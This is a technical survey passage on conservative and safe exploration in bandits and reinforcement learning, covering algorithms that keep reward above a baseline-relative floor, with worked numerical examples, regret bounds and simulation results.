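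Such a method gives predictions without confidence intervals, so the learner can't pick the action with the highest upper bound. Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, draws a candidate action at random. It tries to minimize costs. An action whose predicted cost exceeds the lowest prediction by a gap g gets probability 1/(K + γg), where K is now the number of actions and γ controls exploration. The action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remaining probability. With four actions and γ = 100, an action with a gap of 0.1 gets about 7%, and one with a gap of 0.5 gets about 2%.

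The learner then adds up the predicted costs of its exploratory rounds, the candidate's predicted cost, the baseline's known costs in fallback rounds and a safety margin. It plays the candidate if the sum is at most 1 + α times the baseline's total cost. After m exploratory plays, the margin is

16·√(m·(Reg(m) + log(4/δ))).

This test is demanding. With δ = 0.05 and Reg = 1, the margin is 37 after a single exploratory play. If the baseline's cost is 0.9 per round, the allowance under a 10% ceiling takes about 410 rounds to cover that margin. Deb and colleagues considered using observed costs instead, which would make it easy to prove that the ceiling holds, but they could not then bound the number of fallbacks.

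They prove that the ceiling holds with high probability and that regret is of order

√(K·T·Reg(T)) + K·Reg(T) / (αy·(αy + Δ_l)),

up to terms in log(1/δ), where y is the baseline's lowest cost. For a suitably wide neural network, Reg(T) is of order log T. The cost of caution then grows logarithmically, where CLUCB's stays constant. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, has a leading term that depends on the total cost of the best policy, L⋆, in place of T. If the best policy costs 0.01 per round, L⋆ is 100 after 10,000 rounds, and its square root is 10 instead of 100.

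Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six classification datasets. Each action was a class label, with a loss of 0.01 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. Over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than CLUCB on all six datasets.

This is a mild test of safety. The baseline always gave the same label, which with ten equally common classes means an average loss of 0.901 per round, the same as random guessing. A ceiling 10% above that is 0.991, and over a long run a learner exceeds it only by being wrong more than 99% of the time. The unconstrained versions still exceeded the ceiling in some rounds.

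The problem comes partly from stating the limit in terms of loss, which here is one minus the click rate. If 2% of visitors click on a page, its loss is 0.98, and a ceiling 10% above that is 1.078, which rules out nothing because loss cannot exceed 1. If 90% of visitors click, a ceiling 10% above the page's loss requires a click rate of at least 89%, while a floor 10% below its reward requires only 81%.

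### When the baseline's own reward is uncertain

A company may not know what its current policy would earn from today's visitors. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* includes a version of CLUCB for this case, which compares a lower bound on the reward of the exploratory actions with an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned in the same rounds. The reward still stays above the floor with high probability, but the limit on the number of fallback rounds is now of order d²/(αr)², so a large gap between the baseline and the best action no longer reduces it.

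Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, shows that bounding the two rewards separately can count the same error twice. Suppose the baseline page's estimated reward is 0.5 ± 0.1, and the candidate page is an exact copy of it. With a 10% floor, the candidate's reward minus 0.9 times the baseline's must be at least zero. Separate bounds use the candidate's lowest reward and the baseline's highest, which gives a difference of 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14. But identical pages have the same reward, so the true difference is 0.1 times that reward, or at least 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

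The same thing happens with pages that are similar but not identical. For example, the current page might have features (1, 0) and a new page (1, 0.15). If the estimated weights are 0.5 and 0.4, with independent errors of width 0.1 and 0.3, the new page's estimated reward is 0.56. Most of its uncertainty comes from the first weight, which also determines the baseline's reward.

| Candidate | Lower bound on its reward | 0.9 × upper bound on baseline | Separate bounds | Bound on the difference |
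|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| Similar page | 0.45 | 0.54 | −0.09 | 0.06 |

To bound the difference, the learner subtracts 0.9 times the baseline's features from the candidate's and computes the width of the result. For the similar page, this gives the features (0.1, 0.15) and a width of 0.046, while the separate widths add up to 0.2. With separate bounds, each play of the exact copy of the baseline would lower the recorded budget by 0.14 and each baseline play would raise it by 0.04, so the learner would need 3.5 baseline plays for each play of the copy.

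Cheng's algorithm, Reserve-C4B, keeps a running total of these lower bounds, starting from a reserve the operator chooses. A reserve of 0 gives the usual floor on total reward, and a positive reserve allows a fixed extra shortfall. The learner plays the action with the highest upper bound among those that would keep the total at or above 0. If none qualifies, it plays the baseline, which never lowers the total as long as the baseline's expected reward cannot be negative.

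This running total keeps early pessimistic estimates. If the learner recorded −0.14 for a page in round 5 and has since learned that the page is good, the −0.14 still counts. An extension that Cheng calls prefix refresh recomputes the bound for the whole history from the current confidence set. It then keeps the higher of the new and old totals, because the current set may be worse in some directions than an earlier one. Cheng proves that the floor holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ for both versions, but the paper has no regret bound.

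The simulations had five features, 32 candidates per round, 200 rounds and a 5% floor with no reserve. Before each run, the learner received 20 past observations, either of varied actions or of the baseline alone. The table gives each learner's gain in reward over the baseline, averaged over 256 runs.

| Method | Fallbacks, varied history | Gain | Fallbacks, baseline-only history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
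| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 0.84% | 94.1% | 0.07% |
| Bound on the difference | 19.4% | 5.57% | 91.8% | 0.11% |
| Bound on the difference, with refresh | 0.5% | 6.06% | 12.1% | 1.90% |
| Separate bounds, history revalued as in CLUCB | 81.6% | 1.24% | 83.8% | 0.25% |
| No floor | 0% | 6.13% | 0% | 2.72% |

A company's logs usually resemble the baseline-only history. With that history, bounding the difference hardly helped on its own, because the logs contain nothing about the features that distinguish the candidates. Revaluing the history with separate bounds also did little. Fallbacks fell to 12.1% only when revaluing was combined with bounding the difference.

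None of the learners with a test fell below the floor, while the one without a floor fell below it in 16.4% of runs with baseline-only history. The setup favors Cheng's method because every candidate shared the baseline's main feature and differed only slightly in the rest. When the candidates differed about five times as much, refresh gained 19.8% over the baseline with baseline-only history, and the learner without a floor gained 35.0%. All runs used simulated linear rewards with a known noise level.

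### When people compare two options

Some systems learn from preferences: they show a user two items, such as two answers from a language model, and record which one the user prefers. In the standard model, each item has a utility f, and the probability that x beats y is

1 / (1 + exp(f(y) − f(x))).

The probabilities of comparison outcomes depend only on differences in utility, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of utility. CLUCB's test requires a lower bound on total reward, and that bound may never become tight.

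*Conservative Dueling Bandits* constructs a problem in which this causes linear regret. With a 10% floor, each round offers two items with utilities between 0.5 and 0.725, and the baseline always picks the worse one. No choice can violate the floor, and the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. But comparisons would look the same if every utility were 0.5 lower, so the confidence set always includes that possibility. The test therefore values each exploratory round at no more than 0.225, while the floor requires at least 0.45. As long as the confidence set is valid, the learner falls back on the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long it runs. The paper proves regret of only about 0.0014 per round, but this does not decline over time.

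The result applies to CLUCB's original test. The baseline's known utilities rule out the lower values, but the test does not use them to do so. A test that bounds the difference between the candidate pair and the baseline, as Reserve-C4B does for ordinary rewards, would cancel the unknown level.

The paper's own algorithm, MaxInP-BC, scores an item by its probability of beating the best item on offer, rather than by its utility level, so the best item scores 1/2. The floor applies to the total score of the better item in each pair. If the learner can show that a pair's average utility is within c of the best item's, the better item of the pair scores at least 1/2 − c/4. When the baseline scores 0.4 and the floor is 10% below that, a pair passes without using any budget if c is at most 0.56.

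In fallback rounds, MaxInP-BC shows the baseline item beside the item whose comparison with it is most informative. Any partner is allowed because the floor counts only the better item. If the baseline were shown beside itself, the user's choice would be random, and the learner would stop learning just when it is too uncertain to explore. The width of the chosen comparison is at least half that of the pair the learner rejected, so uncertainty keeps shrinking during fallbacks, and their number has a limit that does not depend on T.

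For a fixed range of utilities, regret is then of order d√T plus a constant due to caution. Choosing informative partners would not fix CLUCB's original test, because the linear-regret result holds whatever partner the learner chooses. A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, extends the approach to non-linear utilities with a regression method, much as C-SquareCB does for costs.

This floor protects users less than it may appear to, because a user can still see a poor item next to the baseline in every fallback round. In the linear experiment, with a 5% floor, the unconstrained learner's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's on average and stayed below the floor for about 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%. Both learners used confidence widths far narrower than the theory prescribes (5% of the prescribed width for MaxInP-BC), so these results are for a tuned version that the proof does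 not cover.

### A floor in every round

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires the expected reward in each round to stay above a threshold b with high probability. In its clinical trial example, each action is a mixture of treatments.

Their method needs a safe action whose expected reward is at least a known value b₀, and the threshold b must be strictly below b₀. The difference b₀ − b is how much the learner can risk in each round. The method also needs linear rewards, a known limit on the length of θ⋆, and a continuous set of actions (an ellipsoid), so that a blend of two actions is also an action. This last condition can hold when the actions are doses of several drugs, but usually not when they are web pages.

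The learner starts by blending the safe action with a random exploratory one. With b₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.45, an exploratory action that might earn nothing can have a weight of 0.1 in the blend. These blends provide information about every component of θ⋆. Once the lower bound on the exploratory action's reward rises to 0.3, its weight can rise to 0.25, and once the bound reaches 0.45, the learner can play the action on its own. As the set of safe actions grows, the safe action with the highest lower bound becomes the starting point for further exploration.

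In other rounds, the learner plays the action that looks best under its current estimate, as long as that action's lower bound meets the threshold. Because the algorithm controls how fast information accumulates in every direction, Khezeli and Bitar obtain an expected regret of order √T·log T. No learner can do better than order √T in this setting, even without a threshold.

The guarantee allows a small probability of failure in each round, and these probabilities add up. At 1% per round, a run of 10,000 rounds could have 100 breaches on average. Khezeli and Bitar let the learner choose a different risk level for each round, so it can use levels that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay below δ. The learner then meets the threshold in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

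*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* applies a per-round floor to many related tasks at once and blends baseline and random actions in the same way. If M tasks with d features share a structure of r dimensions, its regret bound after N rounds grows like √(r·N·M), compared with d·M·√N for learning each task separately. However, the analysis assumes random Gaussian features even after the learner starts choosing its own actions.

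## Baseline policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the learner makes its next decision, whereas a poor page loses one visitor's click without affecting what the next visitor does. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. In each step, the learner observes the current state and picks an action. The state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state. In the episodic setting, the learner follows a policy for H steps, and the process then returns to its starting state. In the average-reward setting, the process continues without resetting.

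Wu and colleagues expected strategies like theirs to carry over to reinforcement learning. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) worked out how in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They first had to define a performance floor that a learner can check.

### A baseline that starts from a bad state

One of their test problems is a warehouse with room for six items. At the start of each month, a manager decides how many items to order. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, storage costs 1 per item, and each sale brings in 8. The baseline policy restocks to four items whenever the stock is lower. If demand is equally likely to be any number from zero to six, the baseline earns 8 per month on average, and a floor 10% below that is 7.2.

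In a bandit, every play of the safe arm adds to the budget, but here the effect depends on the stock. If an exploratory policy has left the warehouse empty, the manager must first spend 12 on a new order, and the baseline's expected reward that month is only about 4.6. Switching to the baseline therefore lowers the budget by 2.6, which takes more than three further months of baseline play to recover.

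No learner can guarantee the most obvious floor, which compares the rewards it has received with those the baseline would have received, because even the optimal policy can have a run of months with few customers. An allowance for bad luck would have to grow like √t.

Garcelon and colleagues also reject a floor on the long-run average reward of the chosen policies, since a policy's reward over a few months can be far from its long-run average. A third option is a floor on the learner's expected reward over all possible runs. But the learner observes only one run, so it would have to simulate itself in an estimated model, and the error would grow over time.

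Their own condition treats the policies chosen so far as fixed. If μₜ is the sequence of policies followed up to step t and π_b is the baseline, then with high probability

E[r₁ + … + rₜ | μₜ] ≥ (1 − α)·E[r₁ + … + rₜ | π_b] for every t,

where both runs begin in the same state. The left side is what this sequence of policies would earn on average if someone ran it again from the start. It counts the cost of an empty warehouse if the policies tend to cause one, but it does not protect a company that was merely unlucky.

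In the episodic setting, this reduces to the bandit floor, with policies as arms and episodes as rounds.

### Two conservative learners

The episodic algorithm, CUCB-VI, builds on UCB-VI, an unconstrained learner that estimates rewards and transition probabilities from past data. UCB-VI adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and works backward from the last step to find the policy with the highest optimistic value. CUCB-VI evaluates that policy again with the bonus subtracted, which gives a lower bound on its expected reward. It then uses a budget test like Conservative UCB's, with these lower bounds for the exploratory episodes, to decide whether to follow the new policy or the baseline for the whole episode.

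The average-reward algorithm, CUCRL2, divides the run into phases and keeps one policy in each. At the start of a phase, it considers every model of the process that fits the data and picks the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any of them. It also computes the lowest average, g, that this policy could have in those models. A phase of n steps then counts toward the budget as

n·(g − (1 − α)·g_b) − s,

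where g_b is the baseline's known average and s, the span, limits how much the starting state can matter. The learner doesn't know in advance how long the next phase will last, so CUCRL2 lets each phase be at most one step longer than the previous one and tests the proposed policy against that maximum.

In the warehouse test, with rewards rescaled between 0 and 1, the baseline has an average reward of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. With a 10% floor, a baseline phase of n months adds 0.0565·n − 0.651 to the recorded budget, an amount that is negative for phases shorter than 12 months. The first phases last only a few months, so the budget falls at first and becomes positive only after about 300 months of baseline play. This accounting is stricter than necessary, because consecutive baseline phases form one long run and could share a single deduction of 0.651.

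Both algorithms have regret of the same order as their unconstrained counterparts, but they rely more on the baseline when there are no resets. The number of episodes in which CUCB-VI follows the baseline grows only logarithmically, while CUCRL2 may follow it for order √T steps. One reason is that the number of phases also grows like √T, and each phase adds another deduction.

CUCRL2 also requires that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out irreversible damage. UCRL2, its unconstrained counterpart, only requires that *some* policy leads from any state to any other. CUCRL2 needs the stronger condition because a lower bound on a bad policy's reward has to allow for the time the policy might spend stuck in a bad state. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative learning requires this condition.

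### Tests on small problems

In the warehouse experiment, the baseline's average reward was 94% of the optimal 0.603. Garcelon and colleagues ran each learner for 70,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 runs. CUCRL2 met the floor at every value of α they tried. UCRL2 fell below it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

A second problem, maintaining a machine with several components, had 121 states. The baseline policy's average reward was 0.82, and the optimum was 0.89. The floor was only 0.1% below the baseline, so even mild exploration could breach it. UCRL2 was below the floor 53% of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns, while CUCRL2 never fell below it.

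The episodic test used a 12-cell grid with a goal and a pit, 10-step episodes and a 5% floor. UCB-VI was below the floor in 83% of the first 300 episodes. These are all small simulated problems in which the learner can count visits to every state.

### From unconstrained bounds to conservative ones

Yang and colleagues use a general method to show that CUCB-VI's bound on the number of baseline episodes is much larger than necessary. The method converts any regret bound for an unconstrained learner into one for a learner that must meet a floor on total reward.

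Let V be the baseline's expected reward per episode and Δ₀ its gap to the optimal policy. Suppose that, on some problem, any unconstrained learner has regret of at least ξ√m after m episodes. This also applies to the exploratory episodes of a conservative learner, taken on their own. The floor lies αV + Δ₀ below the optimum, so the total shortfall of these episodes against the floor is at least

ξ√m − (αV + Δ₀)·m,

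which peaks at ξ²/(4·(αV + Δ₀)). Only baseline episodes can cover the shortfall, and each contributes αV. The learner therefore needs at least ξ²/(4αV·(αV + Δ₀)) of them, and each adds Δ₀ to its regret. A learner that stops exploring before the peak follows the baseline even more often in a long run.

If an unconstrained learner's regret is at most C√m, the saving rule from the bandit case gives an upper bound of the same form, with C in place of ξ. A learner that doesn't know Δ₀ can match this bound if the errors in its lower bounds on its policies' rewards also add up to order C√m.

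For an MDP with a finite number of states, C² and ξ² are both of order H³SA, up to logarithms. CUCB-VI's limit has H⁵S²A instead, which is larger by a factor of H²S, or 1,200 for the grid with 12 states, four actions and 10 steps. Even the smaller limit is 64,000 baseline episodes for this grid when V = 5, Δ₀ = 1 and the floor is 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The method also carries over any gap between the upper and lower bounds for the unconstrained problem. In low-rank MDPs, where d features determine rewards and transitions, the upper and lower bounds on the loss due to caution differ by a factor of dH.

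The lower bound for MDPs assumes that a baseline episode yields a fixed reward and no information about the MDP. In practice, running the baseline produces data about the states it visits and the actions it takes. CUCRL2 learns from this data, while CUCB-VI records only exploratory episodes. A learner that uses the baseline's data might therefore need fewer baseline episodes than the bound implies.

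### A floor in every episode

Reward from earlier episodes does not help a robot that falls and breaks while learning to walk. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the expected reward of every episode to be at least γ, with high probability over the whole run. The learner can no longer use surplus reward from some episodes to offset exploration in others, and has only the slack κ = V − γ within each episode.

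Their algorithm, StepMix, builds a series of policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and an optimistic policy after that. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 2.2, and the learner has computed these lower bounds:

| Steps that follow the baseline | Lower bound on expected reward |
|---|---|
| All three | 2.4 |
| First two | 2.3 |
| First only | 2.0 |
| None | 1.2 |

The second policy is the most exploratory one whose lower bound meets the floor. It differs from the third only in step 2, so StepMix randomizes there, taking the optimistic action with probability (2.3 − 2.2)/(2.3 − 2.0) = 1/3 and the baseline's action otherwise. This lowers the bound to exactly 2.2. StepMix follows the baseline if even the baseline's lower bound is below γ, which can happen early on because the learner doesn't need to know V.

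A simpler version, EpsMix, draws one of the two original policies at random before the episode starts. In the example, it chooses the optimistic policy with probability 1/6. Both algorithms meet the floor only on average over their random choices. When the more exploratory option is drawn, the guaranteed reward falls to 2.0 under StepMix and to 1.2 under EpsMix.

Li and colleagues prove the same order of regret for both. After N episodes, it is

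√(H³SAN) + H³S²A + H³SA·Δ₀·(1/κ² + S/κ),

up to logarithms. The first term is the best possible without a floor, so the stricter requirement adds only a cost that does not grow with √N. Li and colleagues call this cost near-optimal because it resembles Yang and colleagues' lower bound for the weaker floor on total reward. The two are close when κ is at least as large as Δ₀. With κ = 0.1 and Δ₀ = 0.5, the 1/κ² part alone is six times the lower bound.

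If the learner has data from a trusted policy but not the policy itself, it can first derive a baseline from the data. The guarantees then require about H⁵SA/κ̄² recorded episodes, where κ̄ is half the slack of the policy that generated them.

In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, both algorithms met the floor and converged to the optimal policy, while an unconstrained learner fell below the floor in early episodes. Li and colleagues also compared them with two methods for general cost limits, DOPE and OptPess-LP, on a problem with four states. DOPE stopped using the baseline sooner but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never stopped using it.

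### Limits on a separate cost

Those two methods instead enforce a limit on some cost, such as energy use, that is separate from the reward. With a floor on reward, the optimal policy exceeds the floor by Δ₀ + κ, so a learner eventually has enough data to follow it without the baseline. With a separate cost, the best permitted policy may lie exactly at the limit. Any remaining uncertainty about its cost then forces the learner to keep mixing in a safer policy, and the slack affects the main term of the regret.

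In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) reduce this effect by replacing the baseline. They build on the S-OPS algorithm, which randomly chooses either the baseline or an optimistic policy before each episode. Suppose the cost limit is 5, the baseline costs at most 4, and the optimistic policy might cost 9. S-OPS must choose the baseline with probability (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 0.8. If the learner had a safe policy with a cost of 2, it could play the optimistic policy in 43% of episodes instead of 20%.

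Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for such a policy while keeping the expected cost of every episode within the limit. If the original baseline has slack d and the largest slack of any policy is D, it finds a policy with slack of at least D/2 in about 1/(dD) episodes. It then runs S-OPS with this policy as the baseline. Regret after N episodes is of order √N/D + 1/(dD), compared with √N/d for S-OPS with the original baseline. Ignoring other factors, regret for d = 0.1, D = 1 and a million episodes is 1,010 instead of 10,000. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe learner can improve on this dependence on N, d and D by more than logarithmic factors. Their bounds hold even if the losses that the learner tries to minimize change arbitrarily between episodes.

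A learner can also fall back in the middle of an episode. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), does this for problems with continuous states, such as controlling a robot. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the safe policy chooses the action instead. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, SOOPER allows an action with an estimate of 3 but replaces one with an estimate of 5.

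SOOPER trains its exploratory policy in a learned simulation that ends whenever this rule would trigger. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would collect from that point, so it benefits from avoiding the fallback only if it can do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, and they bound the regret. In their experiments, SOOPER was safer and collected more reward than competing methods on two sets of simulated benchmarks. They also tested it on physical hardware.

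Unlike the condition of Garcelon and colleagues, SOOPER's test starts from the learner's current state. The proof therefore needs a safe policy whose expected future cost is no higher than that of the optimal permitted policy in every state. A baseline with a long record may not meet this requirement, because the record covers only the states that the baseline tends to visit.

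## Mixing with the baseline when rewards are adversarial

Confidence bounds work because each option has a fixed mean. If 60% of the last thousand visitors clicked on a page, the learner can bound how badly the page will do with the next thousand. That inference fails if visitors' tastes change with the news, or if an opponent in a game chooses the rewards to hurt the learner. In the adversarial model, the best option is the one that would have earned the most over the whole run. The budget test has an adversarial version, but its floor allows a loss relative to the baseline that grows with the length of the run. Constant regret to the baseline is a stricter requirement. Whether a learner can meet it while keeping regret to the best option of order √T depends on the feedback and the baseline.

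Müller and colleagues came to this question from game theory. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability 1/3. It breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. A standard adversarial learner would soon learn to play paper against that opponent and win an amount proportional to T, but a clever opponent could make it lose an amount of order √T. A learner with both guarantees, and with the equilibrium strategy as its baseline, would beat the rock player while risking only a constant amount. With stakes of 1 per round, Müller and colleagues' result limits its expected loss to 2.

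### Why the feedback matters

Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues showed in 2008 that a learner can achieve both guarantees if it sees the rewards of all options after each round, as Hu and colleagues recount in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*. Playing the baseline doesn't slow such a learner down, because it still sees what every alternative would have earned. They also showed that a learner whose regret to the best option is of order √T, with no extra logarithmic factor, must in the worst case have regret of order √T to the plain average of the options, even if there are only two. A learner with constant baseline regret can therefore achieve √T regret to the best option only up to logarithmic factors.

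With bandit feedback, Lattimore's 2015 result rules out this combination if the baseline is a single fixed arm. *Three Worlds* contains a short proof for two arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arm gives 1 or 0, with a mean of either 0.5 − ε or 0.5 + ε. Suppose the learner's baseline regret never exceeds 1. If the other arm is worse, each play of it adds ε to the baseline regret on average, so the learner can play it at most 1/ε times on average. With ε = 1/22, the limit is 22 plays, but the learner needs about 1/(4ε²), or 121, plays to tell whether the arm is better or worse. Such a learner will often stay with the safe arm even when the other arm is better. Its expected regret in that case is at least T/330, which is about 3,000 after a million rounds.

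If the learner is allowed to lose a larger constant B to the baseline, the lower bound on regret falls only in proportion. It becomes T/(330B), as long as B is at most √T/30. Even if the allowed loss to the baseline grew like log T, the learner would still be forced to incur regret of order T/log T.

This result does not apply to a floor that permits losing a fraction α of the safe arm's reward, because the permitted loss grows with the run. With a safe arm of mean 0.5 and a 10% floor, the learner may lose 0.05 per round. The 121 test plays lose about 5.5 in total if the other arm is worse, and the permitted loss reaches that amount after 110 rounds. Lattimore's general bound, of order TK/B for K arms, also supports this, since replacing B with the total permitted loss αμ₀T gives K/(αμ₀), which does not grow with T.

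### A baseline that explores

Müller and colleagues keep the constant limit but require the baseline to randomize over all actions, choosing each with probability at least δ. (Elsewhere in bandit theory, δ usually stands for a failure probability.) A company could, for example, show its current page to 80% of visitors and each of four alternatives to 5%. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that copies this baseline observes each alternative about 500 times and has no baseline regret.

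The guarantee is then relative to the mix's reward, not the current page's. If the current page has a mean of 0.5 clicks per round, one alternative has 0.6 and the other three have 0.4, the mix averages 0.49. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 fewer clicks than the current page would get, and it would be 1,000 fewer if nobody clicked on the alternatives. A company that now shows a single page has to accept this loss before the guarantee is of any use.

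The algorithm adapts Phased Aggression, the method Even-Dar and colleagues designed for learners that see all rewards. It combines the baseline with an exploratory learner, which gets a weight w. In each round, the combined learner does the following:

1. With probability w, it takes an action from the exploratory learner. Otherwise it takes one from the baseline.
2. It observes the action's loss, which is 1 minus the reward, and divides it by the overall probability of choosing that action. All other actions get an estimated loss of 0 for the round.
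3. The exploratory learner shifts probability away from actions with high estimated total losses.
4. If the baseline's estimated loss in the current phase exceeds that of the best single action by more than 2R, a new phase begins. The weight w doubles, and the exploratory learner starts again from equal probabilities.

The estimates in step 2 are correct on average. If a page has a 5% chance of being shown and nobody ever clicks on it, its estimated loss is 20 in one round out of 20 and 0 in the others, which averages to its true loss of 1.

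R is an upper bound on the exploratory learner's regret within a phase, and w starts at 1/R. As long as w is at most 1/2, every action has a probability of at least δ/2, so no estimated loss exceeds 2/δ. The bound R can therefore hold for the estimated losses in every run, not only on average.

### Why the total loss is at most 1

In phase k, the combined learner puts weight w = 2^(k−1)/R on the exploratory learner and the rest on the baseline, so its estimated regret to the baseline is w times the exploratory learner's. The exploratory learner's regret to any option is at most R, so the combined learner's estimated regret to the baseline in phase k is at most wR = 2^(k−1).

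A phase ends only if the baseline has fallen more than 2R behind the best action. The exploratory learner is at most R behind that action, so it must be at least R ahead of the baseline. With weight w, the combined learner has gained at least wR = 2^(k−1). The gains from completed phases therefore pay for almost all of what the current phase can lose:

| Phase | Weight w | Most the phase can lose | Least that earlier phases gained | Largest possible total loss |
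|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/R | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/R | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8/R | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Last | 1 | R | R − 1 | 1 |

In the last phase, the learner no longer uses the baseline, and the limit R holds only on average. The gains and losses in the table are also calculated from estimated losses, which match the true losses only on average. The proof therefore shows that *expected* baseline regret is at most 1, but the regret in a single run can be higher.

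Conservative UCB also uses past gains to allow exploration, but it accumulates them by playing the safe arm, whose reward is above the floor. Here the floor is the baseline's own reward, so playing the baseline gains nothing. The weight can rise only when there is evidence that the exploratory learner has beaten the baseline.

### What the constant limit costs in regret

There are about log₂ R phases, and each adds at most about 2R to the regret against the best action. Müller and colleagues set R to (1/δ)·√(2T log K), where K is the number of actions, so total regret is of order √T/δ up to logarithmic factors.

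In runs of ordinary length, such a learner hardly explores beyond the baseline. In the example with five pages and δ = 0.05, R is about 3,600 for a run of 10,000 rounds, and the baseline would have to fall about 7,200 behind before w could double. But the mix is only 0.11 per round worse than the best page, or 1,100 over the run, so w would stay at its starting value of 1/3,600. A first doubling becomes likely only in runs of more than about 430,000 rounds.

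Some dependence on δ is unavoidable. Müller and colleagues prove that any learner with constant baseline regret must have worst-case regret of order √(T/δ), up to smaller terms. This is because such a learner can play a slightly worse action only about as often as the baseline does, or δT times. With δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, that is 500 plays, enough to detect a difference of about 1/√500 = 0.045. If the action is actually better by that much and the learner fails to detect it, the learner forgoes about 450 in reward over the run, which is √(T/δ).

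The upper bound exceeds this by a factor of 1/√δ, or 4.5 in the example. For rewards with fixed means, Müller and colleagues close the gap with a different algorithm. It starts from the baseline's probabilities and changes them only if the confidence intervals show that the change cannot lower the expected reward. With high probability, each mix is then at least as good as the one before it, so the learner's expected reward never falls below the baseline's.

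### Tests on a small poker game

Equilibrium strategies in games often give some actions no probability. In that case, Müller and colleagues run the algorithm on only the actions the equilibrium uses. The limit on losses still holds, but the learner is now compared with the best strategy that uses only those actions, which may not be the best overall.

They did this in Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, using an extension of the algorithm to games with several moves. They compared it with equilibrium play and with online mirror descent, a standard adversarial learner, over 1,000 rounds, repeated five times. When the three methods played each other, neither the new algorithm nor the equilibrium player lost money, and both won a significant amount from mirror descent.

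The methods also played against opponents with specific weaknesses. Against one that always bluffed with a jack, the equilibrium player won nothing. Mirror descent lost money at first and later won steadily. The new algorithm did about as well as the equilibrium player early on, then began to win at about the same rate as mirror descent. Against an opponent that played at random in a fifth of the rounds and otherwise followed the equilibrium, the new algorithm did only slightly better than equilibrium play.

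These opponents did not react to the learner. An opponent that did react could play badly until the learner began to exploit it, then switch to the equilibrium strategy. The limit on losses would still hold, but the learner might win little. Müller and colleagues leave open how much a learner can gain from opponents that adapt.

### When outcomes arrive late

The restart test assumes that the learner sees each loss immediately. But a purchase may follow a click by days, and a patient's outcome may take months. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends phased aggression to feedback with arbitrary delays. Its bounds depend on the total delay D, which is the sum of the delays of all outcomes, measured in rounds. If every outcome takes 50 rounds to arrive, D is 500,000 after 10,000 rounds.

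The exploratory learner is now Banker-OMD, an existing method for delayed feedback. It gives each past outcome a limited amount of influence on later decisions. When too few outcomes have arrived to supply the influence a decision requires, Banker-OMD uses equal probabilities to make up the rest.

Delay misleads the restart test because the test can use only the outcomes that have arrived. They may show the baseline 2R behind the best action, while the missing outcomes include several heavy losses for that same action. The exploratory learner would then have gained less than R over the baseline, too little to pay for the next phase. Hu and colleagues therefore raise the threshold from 2R to 2R plus a slack of

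(√(8D + 1) − 1)/δ.

The slack covers the most that the missing outcomes could change the comparison. If m outcomes are missing at once, the most recent has a delay of at least 1, the one before it at least 2, and so on, so D is at least m(m + 1)/2. This limits m to about √(2D). Each missing estimate can change the comparison by at most 2/δ, and multiplying the two limits gives the slack.

For D = 500,000 and δ = 0.05, the slack is about 40,000, which allows for almost 1,000 missing outcomes. With a steady delay of 50 rounds, at most 50 outcomes are missing at any time, and they could change the comparison by at most 2,000. The slack is large because it has to cover any pattern of delays with the same total.

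The learner does not know D in advance, so it starts with a guess of 1 and uses two kinds of restart:

- A soft restart occurs when the baseline has fallen behind by more than the threshold. The weight on exploration doubles, as in ordinary phased aggression.
- A hard restart occurs when the total delay exceeds the current guess. The learner raises the guess to about twice the delay it has seen, recalculates the threshold and returns w to its low starting value.

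### Checking the Prudent-Banker guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove constant baseline regret only in their corollary for immediate feedback. With delays, their main theorem gives O(1 + log D), although their abstract gives O(1) for both cases. The proof limits baseline regret to 1 between hard restarts, and there can be about log₂ D restarts, so the total limit is 20 for D = 500,000. This is far below the 500 that a 10% floor would allow over 10,000 rounds with a safe arm of mean 0.5.

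For immediate feedback, the paper also improves the regret to the best action from √T/δ to √(T/δ), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. Müller and colleagues bound the squared loss estimates by their largest possible value, which is of order 1/δ², while Hu and colleagues use an average, which is of order 1/δ.

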